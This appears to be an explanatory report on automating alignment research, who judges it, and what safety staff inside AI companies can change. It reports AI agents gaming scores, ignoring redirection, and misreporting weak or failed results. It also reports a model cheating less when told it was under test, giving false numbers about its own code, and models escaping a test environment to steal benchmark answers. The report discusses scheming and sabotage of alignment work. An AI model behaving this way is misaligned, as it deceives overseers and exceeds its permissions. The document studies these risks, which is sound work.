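Even a fairly good test may stop being informative after a while. On deception, a method from the middle of the rankings did as well in Petri audits as the winner, scoring 5.4 and 5.7 on a ten-point scale where lower is safer. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two failures, so it's unclear how general this is. But a lab that watched only the main score might spend days of agent time raising it without making its model any safer.

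Agents also sometimes gamed the scoring in ways that none of the April authors had predicted, and they found new ways after the authors patched the set-up. Anthropic disqualified the entries it detected and says people still need to inspect the results and the methods. In August, an AI monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of those 39 became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts to misbehave still tend to show up in its written reasoning. This may not be true of later models.

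People still have to choose which problems to work on. This includes noticing failures that are too new or rare to have a benchmark, because agents would have no score to improve. People also have to build the measures. In the August study, the researchers read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each candidate benchmark before accepting it. Finally, people have to decide what counts as success. A method could pass the August study's check even if it made a model about ten points worse at following instructions, and another lab might reasonably find that loss unacceptable.

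This fits Africa's view that people will keep turning vague worries into precise questions for longer than they will keep running experiments. It also means that someone who designs evaluations can have more effect than someone who proposes methods, because teams of agents will spend days pursuing whatever that person decides to measure. Just reading the agents' work could occupy many people, since the August agents produced 1,601 write-ups.

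AI may take over some of this work too. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a full evaluation, and training models to forecast which failures the next generation of AI will have. Both would leave people with less to do, but someone would still have to decide whether to trust the evaluations and forecasts.

### What happens when the score is poor or missing

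The closest thing to an independent follow-up is *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, in which Arcadia Impact's alignment team describes three of its own automated runs. Each run used a group of four to six Claude agents and typically lasted about 16 hours.

In the most successful run, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that it would survive later training. The score did not work properly, and the agents reached the top score almost immediately, so they built harder tests and used them to find better methods. A second run went much the same way. These runs count against the idea that only people can design evaluations, at least when the goal is clear and the agents can check for themselves whether they have reached it.

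In another run that went badly, the team asked agents to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions, and had an AI judge score each version. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. When the researchers stepped in and asked for good science, the agents still gave priority to the original instruction to raise the score. The team thinks that fixing the post's conclusion in advance may have encouraged this. Still, a person who wants to redirect agents mid-run may have to change what the score rewards, since asking may not be enough.

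In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score altogether. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results as they would a conference submission. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in Anthropic's August study, and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper.

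The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to the original authors'. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

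A human supervisor might have corrected much of this in a few short meetings, by telling the agents to use real data, drop a failing approach, or keep going while they still had money. Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether such advice would have rescued the papers. They studied only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. So far, the same model has needed no human ideas when it had good benchmarks, but has done poorly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. Research of this kind also needs people to judge the results, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) warns that flawed human judgement could let an agent's errors through.

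## Who judges alignment research that no benchmark can score?

Anthropic's agents did well on problems whose solutions a program could score. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Much of the research behind a decision to release a model is like that, so someone has to read it and decide whether to believe it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analysed this problem in an April 2025 essay on automating alignment research safely. The goal is AI that can do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This requires developers to tell good alignment research from bad, because they use that judgement both to train the AI and to notice when something has gone wrong. If they judge badly, the AI may exploit flaws in the grading, tell its readers what they already think, or produce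 work that nobody knows how to assess.

### Output and process

Suppose some professors write a string theory textbook and you want to know whether it's accurate. You could learn enough string theory to check the text, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation. Or you could find out who the professors are and how they wrote and checked the book, which is process-focused evaluation. Most people do both, and rely more on the process when they can't judge the output.

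Human researchers learn a lot about how their colleagues work without trying to. A team leader who can't check every line of a colleague's analysis usually has good reason to think the colleague wanted the right answer. It's harder to know this about an AI, so reviewers have to check its output more carefully than a person's. They may also disagree about what they find. Alignment researchers don't agree on which existing human work is good, so whether an AI's work is "as good as the top experts" depends partly on who picks the experts.

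AI can help people check output. Reviewers can split a hard question into easier ones, or have two models debate it and judge the point that decides the debate. Carlsmith isn't sure how much this can help. A huge team of average crowdworkers probably couldn't judge a new piece of string theory research, even if they divided up the work and listened to AI systems debate it. But at first, labs only need to judge research as good as that of top human experts, which should be much easier than judging superhuman research.

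Process-focused evaluation of an AI is mostly about generalisation, meaning whether a model that works honestly and carefully where people can check it will do the same where they can't. Researchers can test the model's behaviour in many situations or examine its internal workings. They could also train a model to imitate one trusted researcher, then see how closely it matches that person on new problems. Nobody knows yet whether this would work, and most researchers haven't written enough to train on.

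### Empirical and conceptual research

Some alignment research aims to raise a number, like the automated experiments at Anthropic, but more of it resembles ordinary science. For example, a team might claim that a pattern inside a model causes it to deceive users. Other researchers can suppress the pattern and see whether the deception stops. They may disagree about what the result means, but each interpretation makes further predictions they can test. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating this empirical work, because people have a good record of settling such questions in physics and biology. Companies also want to automate those sciences, so they have commercial reasons to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

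Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that neither experiments nor formal proof can settle by the time people need to judge it. One example is a safety case, an argument that a particular model is safe enough to use. People can test many of its individual claims, but they can't safely test the whole argument, because that would mean giving a possibly dangerous model the chance to do harm. They have to judge it by thinking and arguing, and people have a much weaker record with this method than with experiments or formal proof. Philosophers and futurists, for instance, often disagree for a very long time.

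Research can be very abstract without being conceptual in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity isn't conceptual, because it made predictions that other scientists could check. Some early proposals for supervising AI through debate were conceptual when researchers published them in 2018, but better models have since made them easier to test.

Carlsmith wants to automate empirical work first and use it to make conceptual work easier to check. Large numbers of AIs could run experiments on which oversight methods catch errors, how models generalise, and how to detect hidden goals. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. If a review method reliably finds the planted errors, people have some reason to trust it on other papers.

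Catching planted errors is only some reason to trust a review, because the test covers only errors that a person or an AI thought of. A reviewer can usually confirm a flaw once an AI points it out, but if the AI finds nothing, the reviewer can't tell whether the paper is sound or the AI missed something. Carlsmith also accepts that these experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, which have few agreed answers to score against. Researchers would have to do much of the testing in other fields and hope the lessons carry over.

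Who judges this research matters more if the plan needs a lot of conceptual work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that labs can build the first expert-level AI alignment researcher without major conceptual advances. Even then, someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk, which is partly conceptual work.

### When the AI may be scheming

An AI system is scheming if it pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. If a reviewer can rule this out, they only have to look for honest mistakes, which tend to occur where the AI is weak. A scheming AI would put its errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. It might also hold back good research, leaving the reviewer no flaw to find. It could do excellent work in biology while sabotaging alignment research, so its success in other sciences would be less reassuring.

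Scheming also undermines process evidence, because a scheming model can behave well whenever it seems to be under test. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) showed how a model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested. Given a task with an obvious way to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

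On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 hardly ever seemed to cheat. When an automated grader flagged a few solutions, peralice at first believed the model's account and suspected a bug in the grader, but a closer look showed that the model had given false numbers for what its code was doing. A reviewer who relies on a model's good behaviour in tests, or on its own description of its work, can therefore reach the wrong conclusion. These results are tentative, come from a couple of days' work, and don't show that the model has a hidden long-term goal.

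Carlsmith describes several ways to automate alignment research despite the risk of scheming. The first AI systems capable of this research might not scheme, and Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of April 2025 were actively doing so. Labs might also learn to detect or prevent scheming. Otherwise, they could use AI systems that may be scheming, but only for research whose output people can check very thoroughly. This would work better for experiments than for safety cases, and Carlsmith considers it dangerous enough that labs should look for another plan first.

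### Convincing mistakes without sabotage

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment could fail catastrophically even if no AI sabotages it. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps produce an overall safety assessment of the next, an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming. If an assessment is convincing but wrong, the lab deploys a misaligned model and may then use it to help assess its successor.

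The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Deciding whether a picture shows a bus is fuzzy, but it's easy to supervise because people are good at it. The dangerous tasks to automate are fuzzy ones where people's judgement is systematically wrong. If a lab trains agents on human approval for these tasks, the agents will learn to make the mistakes that people approve of.

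In most fields, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and the field dropped the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Being wrong in the meantime did little harm. In alignment, a lab might discover its mistake only by deploying a dangerous model.

Two of these tasks are especially important for a safety assessment. One is deciding what test results mean. Researchers can't give a dangerous model a real chance to do serious harm, so they use substitutes, such as weaker models or artificial scenarios, and must judge how well the results apply to the real case.

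The other is adding up evidence that isn't independent. Suppose ten papers, treated as independent, reduce the estimated chance that a model is scheming from 50% to 0.1%, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there's a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are uninformative, the chance of scheming is about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or roughly 5%. This is fifty times higher, even though no paper misreported its results. The numbers are illustrative, but Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem and point out that existing methods such as AI debate have no good way to handle it.

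People make these mistakes too, but the paper gives several reasons to expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain are more likely to be ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and they may produce so much research that reviewers have to rush.

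This argument is untested, since nobody has compared how many errors slip through in human and AI alignment research. But it gives some reason to doubt Carlsmith's optimism about empirical work, because even a routine experiment involves decisions about what to test and how to read the result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a simple case from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the text limit for other models too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful reader of the set-up could catch this error, but it would be much harder to catch in one of a thousand experiments.

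### How far AI can replace human judges

That pilot experiment was part of a test in which Epoch AI grades models on its staff's tasks by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Hong and colleagues report that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones that involve judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Judging a safety case is closer to the open-ended tasks. In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, for Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met its employee standard. However, Epoch now partly automates at least one simple task, making basic charts, because Fable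 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try.

An agent's assessment of its own research isn't reliable. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains.

The largest comparison of human and AI judgement comes from other sciences. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated the novelty, feasibility and other qualities of research ideas that AI had generated from their own papers. Automated judges, even leading models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. Giving them relevant papers to read, or telling them to act as a scientist, helped only a little. A fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings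 beat the leading models by up to 27% and was about as consistent with the scientists as human peer reviewers are.

So AI judges can learn a good deal of human research taste if they have enough human ratings. This project collected 25,139 sets of ratings, but alignment is a young field with few experts, and Carlsmith lists the lack of such data as a separate obstacle to automation. People with good judgement might therefore be most useful before crunch time, rating research for AI to learn from. But the AI would also learn the raters' faults, and the scientists in this study favoured ideas that resembled their own.

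Matching human peer reviewers is also a fairly low bar. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

AI reviewers are already useful critics. When Kirgis and colleagues had agents write two papers, AI reviewers raised many of the problems that human experts later found, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. But both papers were weak, so the result doesn't show whether the same reviewers would reject a convincing paper with a hidden flaw. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that another AI reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, can't be trusted on its own.

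Human judges also decide which questions deserve an answer, and AI has been slower to improve at this. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, says that GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of the comparisons on design, while Claude Fable 5.1 was the only model that clearly beat Snyder on choice of question. That exception shows that this limit isn't fixed. Hall and Myers also mention analyses of "experimental research taste" in which AI now exceeds a human expert baseline.

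For now, labs have good reason to use AI to search for flaws and to have people decide whether the evidence that survives this search is good enough. Human review need not slow all the research to human speed. Carlsmith suggests that people could review automated research while it continues and step in only when they find a problem.

### Why a judge's motives matter

Competent people can disagree about the same evidence on a fuzzy task, which leaves a reviewer more room to reach the verdict that suits them. The reviewer's motives matter little on a crisp task, because someone else can check the proof or rerun the code.

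A simple model shows how. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, G the gain from releasing it if it's safe, and L the loss if it isn't. Release is worthwhile if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, which means that

p < G / (G + L)

If the loss is 99 times as large as the gain, the reviewer should approve the model only if p is below 1%. Another reviewer might feel the full gain, perhaps because they own shares in the company, but only a tenth of the loss, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Their cutoff would be 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9%. In the example of the ten papers, where the risk was about 5%, the first reviewer would block the release and the second would approve it, even if they agreed about every fact.

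A reviewer's motives can also affect the estimate of p. A reviewer who wants a favourable answer can treat the ten papers as independent and report a risk of 0.1%. Because no formula can determine exactly how much the papers have in common, it would be hard to prove that the reviewer had done anything wrong, and more skill might only help them defend the estimate more persuasively.

We lack direct evidence about safety reviewers. The study in which scientists preferred ideas like their own shows that prior commitments can influence judgement, but it didn't test the effect of money or career pressure. Kirgis and colleagues similarly worried that the graders in their study might have preferred their own approach to a question over the agents'.

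Safety-minded reviewers can be biased too. Someone who has warned about AI for years might reject sound work because they want the evidence to prove them right. A mistaken rejection is less serious than a mistaken approval, because a lab can often correct the rejection by running more tests but may not be able to undo a catastrophic release. But a reviewer who objects to everything will soon be easy to ignore, and a long delay can let a less careful competitor take the lead.

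### Can rules and outside checks replace trust?

A lab may not need to trust its reviewers' motives if it has written standards, uses outside reviewers, and publishes its evidence. These measures all help, though they help more with some kinds of research than others.

If a lab sets its tests and its 1% cutoff before it sees any results, a reviewer can't quietly loosen them afterwards. Standards can also require reviewers to show how they combined the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how claims depend on each other. A reviewer who treats ten related papers as independent has to show that assumption in the diagram. However, people still have to choose the numbers, and they can only include connections they know about. A fixed standard also gives AI agents a target, and Anthropic's agents have shown they are good at raising a score without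 fixing the underlying problem.

An outside reviewer may have no financial interest in the result, and using several reviewers can average out individual quirks, though not a mistake they all share. Reviewers also need time. The graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had spent months on the same research questions, and each review took days, which is one reason the study covered only two papers. A conference reviewer with a few hours may not be able to tell whether a finding is correct. Auditors and other outsiders can also judge only what a company lets them see.

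Publishing evidence lets many more people look for problems. An outsider, peralice, took only days to find that Fable 5.2 had misreported its own code, but the model was already in public use by then. Publication can also mislead if a company leaves out its failures. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can cheaply generate many AI papers, submit them all, and announce only the ones that reviewers accept. A company could do the same with safety tests.

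A rule that companies must publish every attempt would help with this, but someone would have to read them all. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents regularly condense a body of research into a few new, highly informative results. To check that nothing important is missing, a separate agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new results. People could then examine those few results closely. The idea is untested, and reviewers would have to trust the agent's check.

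For empirical research, these measures can replace much of the personal trust, since a stranger with the code and enough computing power can repeat the experiment. They help less with the overall safety assessment, because a person still has to judge how far the evidence applies to a new model. A company can also rewrite its own standards when they become inconvenient, so it matters a lot whether the people who must approve the change are willing to refuse.

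## What can a small safety-minded staff change inside an AI company?

Some AI companies employ very few people who would refuse to approve a weaker safety standard. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops control techniques, asked what such a small group could still achieve.

### Ten people in a rushed company

Shlegeris begins with four levels of caution among AI developers. The most cautious developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if a model tries pretty hard to get past the safeguards. Shlegeris thinks competition will probably keep companies from being this careful. A "rushed reasonable" developer means well but has too little time to do the job properly. A "rushed unreasonable" developer is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.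 At the last level, a developer at war considers losing to its enemy as bad as losing control to AI, so it accepts far more risk.

In Shlegeris's scenario, the ten people work at a rushed, unreasonable company. Its leaders sometimes talk about the dangers of AI but don't take misalignment very seriously, perhaps least of all the possibility that a model is scheming. Shlegeris gives the ten three tasks: gathering concrete evidence of risk, which might persuade the company to do more; adding safeguards that make an escape or another disaster less likely; and doing alignment research, so that the company ends up with a model it can more safely rely on.

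Like many start-ups, the company mostly lets people pursue projects they care about. But the ten safety-minded staff have little political capital, so they have to be easier to tolerate than to fire. Their safeguards must use few resources and require almost no work from other employees, who would soon remove anything that slowed them down. The safeguards can be as complicated as the team likes, provided only the team has to deal with the complexity. For example, ten people could review records of what the company's AI agents did the previous day, but they probably couldn't make every engineer get approval before starting an agent.

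Shlegeris expects many more people who worry about AI risk to work outside the company than inside it, and wants them to do research that the ten inside can use. If the careless company is clearly in the lead, more careful competitors might do more good by developing safeguards for it to adopt than by perfecting their own. If several companies are about equally advanced, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company, and people at more careful companies should do the research meant to benefit everyone else.

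### What colleagues will put up with

Other researchers disputed several parts of this in the comments, starting with how much computing power the ten would get. If the company has 1,000 researchers, ten of them make up 1%. Shlegeris assumed they would get 3% of the computing power, because Ryan Greenblatt had argued that the company would find some of their projects obviously reasonable, such as monitoring how staff use AI internally. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, estimated perhaps 0.3%, reasoning that safety teams need less computing power than teams that train models and that the company would value safety work less.

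Shah also thinks 0.3% is enough for useful safety work, so the tenfold disagreement may not matter much. If AI labour is proportional to computing power, 0.3% would give the ten people 300 of a lab's 100,000 AI researchers. That is three times as many as Cotra fears a whole lab might assign to safety.

Shah's main objection was that almost every useful measure disturbs other people's work, because production systems are complicated and even getting the necessary information means bothering colleagues. Another commenter added that engineers usually move on once something just about works, so they need a good reason to accept a change that might break it. Shlegeris replied that Google's systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten people would mainly work on AI the company uses internally.

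Shah made one exception for monitoring internal AI use after the fact, especially if the same analysis produces information the company wants. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A small team that checked the test records every day might have noticed sooner without delaying anyone's experiments, though still only after the models had escaped. Stopping an agent before it acts usually requires changes to systems that other teams run.

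One commenter suggested safeguards that also improve the product, such as catching jailbreak attempts. Colleagues would accept these most easily, but a company has commercial reasons to build them anyway. The ten safety-minded staff add more by doing work that nobody else at the company would do, though they will also find that work the hardest to justify.

The commenters described other ways for the plan to fail:

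- The company might keep its teams in separate silos. The ten would then have to persuade someone on each risky project to do the checking for them. Shah thinks information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people, even if nobody intends it.
- Managers might decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. They might also stop the ten from publishing evidence of risk, or from looking for it.
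- AI might do so much of the research that a few trusted employees can run the most advanced project in secret.

The secret project is probably the most serious, because the ten can't monitor a system they don't know exists. Hiding one also becomes easier as AI improves. A company that needs 1,000 researchers to build its best model can hardly hide the project from its safety staff, but one that needs twenty people and many agents might be able to.

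Shah doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve much, and someone who replied agreed that some of them would need unusual drive and political skill. Hiring ten people for research ability alone could therefore change very little.

### Who decides how much AI works on safety

The ten staff Shlegeris describes mostly work within whatever budget the company gives them. To change that budget, they need institutional weight, meaning the ability to change what an organisation decides. It can come from formal authority, from the trust of people in charge, or from leverage, such as skills the company can't easily replace.

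Cotra fears that a lab will put only 100 of its 100,000 AI researchers on safety. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a large corporation finds it hard to do anything abruptly, and that labs will be under tremendous pressure to stay ahead just when they are supposed to redirect their AI labour to safety. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that a company might spend much of a short window debating the change. Cotra would rather see labs raise the safety share step by step as their models improve, so that the last step is small. Two labs that both want to devote more computing power to safety can't simply agree to devote half of it, because such a contract would probably break antitrust law.

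Researchers currently have some say in how much safety work a lab does. Arb Research, in its 2025 review of technical AI safety, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that researchers "work on what they're going to work on". If many of them choose safety projects, the safety share rises without any decision by executives. AI agents don't choose employers or projects in this way. They work on whatever the company gives them computing power to do, so as AI takes over more of the research, the choice passes from hundreds of researchers to the few executives who allocate computing power.

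A safety-minded person can affect that choice directly by becoming one of those executives or winning the trust of one. Someone who runs a research group can move part of its budget without asking anyone. Staff with less authority can still push for information. Cotra would like labs to report how much of their human labour, AI labour and fine-tuning effort goes to safety. Once executives see these figures every quarter, employees can object when they fall.

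The power to delay a release also gives safety staff influence, because a company may agree to more safety work to get its product out on time. How much influence depends on who can overrule the delay. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews risks internally. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, no procedure connected the results of dangerous-capability tests to decisions about deployment.

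A committee that company leaders can override may still have some influence. If it objects in writing, an executive who goes ahead anyway has to take responsibility for the decision, and may later have to explain it to a board, a court or the public. But this works much better if the objection will eventually reach one of them.

### What happened to Superalignment

OpenAI has tried to reserve computing power for safety in advance. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

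OpenAI promised Superalignment 20% of the computing power it had at the time, so even if it kept the promise, the team's share of the total would shrink as the company grew. If a lab's computing power tripled every year, for example, the original stock would be one twenty-seventh of the total after three years, and 20% of that stock would be only about 0.7% of the total. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* thought that 3% of a lab's computing power would probably be more than OpenAI had promised.

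According to the same commenter, OpenAI did not keep it and "yanked" the computing power. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Arb Research found no named successor in late 2025, although OpenAI still had teams working on alignment, safety systems and preparedness for dangerous capabilities.

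Superalignment had much more than Shlegeris's ten people would have, including a public promise and a leader near the top of the company. However, nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the promise, and the public version had no schedule for checking whether the team was getting its share. Sutskever had also lost standing after he and other board members removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, only for Altman to return within a week.

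Altman returned because of the staff. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. The board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without its researchers. So employees can overturn even a board's decision if nearly all of them act together and have somewhere else to go. These employees acted to support the chief executive and, since many held equity, partly to benefit themselves. It's much harder to imagine nine in ten employees threatening to leave over the safety share.

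### Safety teams in 2026

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, made a rough estimate of how many employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work on safety. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts the total at about 373 of more than 11,000, or 3.4%. About 200 of them work at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

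These figures depend heavily on what counts as safety work. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on improving the behaviour of current models through repeated training, mostly in labs' ordinary product-training teams. Someone who teaches a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests might count as safety staff or product staff. A headcount also doesn't measure how much AI labour goes to safety, since a lab could employ 200 safety researchers and give them hardly any chips.

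| Company | Full-time safety staff, March 2026 | Findings of the Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 200 | leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Anthropic | about 170 with Google DeepMind | best governance grade of the nine companies (B), but weaker pause commitments |
| Google DeepMind | about 170 with Anthropic | unclear who can halt a deployment independently of executives |
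| Meta | not counted | enforces a non-disparagement agreement and suppresses dissent in other ways |
| xAI | two or three | no evidence of a meaningful safety team |

Shlegeris imagined ten safety-minded people at a careless company, and by Olson's count xAI had fewer than ten. One more capable person would raise the number at xAI by a third or a half, compared with 0.5% at OpenAI.

It's harder to find out whom the safety staff report to. Anca Dragan is Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment, Summer Yue is Meta's director of alignment and risk, and Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. These titles suggest that all three companies give the work some seniority, but an outsider can't tell from them whether any of these people can stop a release or who sets their computing budgets.

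Having many safety-minded employees hasn't prevented companies from weakening their commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic did this despite employing many people who take catastrophic risk very seriously, including some of its founders. They may have judged that pausing alone would let a less careful company take the lead. If so, more employees who shared that judgement wouldn't have changed the decision.

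### Collective letters

Staff who can't change a decision alone can act together. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection from retaliation when they warn about AI risks. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements that kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Shortly before the letter, OpenAI had dropped a rule that departing staff could lose shares they had earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. It dropped the rule after the press reported on it and on a researcher who had refused to sign.

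The letter of July 2026 had many more signatories. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of many AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by 2 August. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) lists xAI, Mistral, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories' employers. Dragan and Yue signed the letter, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

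The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of them don't want a pause, only the option of one later. A letter like this puts little pressure on Amodei or Pachocki, who signed it themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said in a personal comment that he would also like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

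Politicians and executives paid attention to the issue after the letter was published. The next day, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and in September several labs signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. The letter may have helped, but it is hard to tell how much. Anthropic and OpenAI had already endorsed the option of a pause, provided other companies and countries also stopped. The Hugging Face break-in had also alarmed people inside and outside the labs, which gave executives another reason to speak up.

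The new letter also had much less leverage than the 2023 letter at OpenAI. Its signatories did not threaten to leave, and even if all 1,324 had worked at the four labs in Olson's count, they would have made up only about 12% of the staff, compared with more than 90% at OpenAI in 2023. The letter's main value may be that employees now know how many of their colleagues agree with them, which could make a more demanding letter easier to organise.

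### Resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. His reason was that researchers who see the dangers keep working because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

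Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months when he left, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes him as having spent three years at the lab, but most of that time was at OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares made his warning more credible because he no longer gained from a higher valuation of the company, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that the race would force it to do so later.

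His announcement had more than 115 million views within two days. Hubinger replied that he agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. So a researcher who had been at the company for four months got a public admission from the person responsible for that work. The early coverage doesn't mention any change in Anthropic's plans, though two days would have been too soon to expect one.

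Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and not on safety, so the company lost someone who was making its models more capable. Even if that resignation did some good, a safety researcher's might not, because the company would lose someone who might have made its models safer.

### Staying or leaving

Shlegeris usually advises safety staff against leaving a company that has very few of them. At a company with three, one departure removes a third of the people who might monitor its models or argue for a safer plan. The case for staying is weaker at Anthropic, where many others would try to put reasonable safeguards in place. Shlegeris still thinks Anthropic can be a good place to work, mainly for doing safety research that other companies can use.

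Most of the leavers Shlegeris had spoken to had found their company very unpleasant to work at and expected to do better research elsewhere; they weren't really protesting. Another commenter counted about six people who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they left. One former employee said that distrust of OpenAI's leaders had been a significant reason to leave, but its safety policies had not. These people knew more about their chances of changing anything than an outside adviser does, so their departures are some evidence that the chances were poor.

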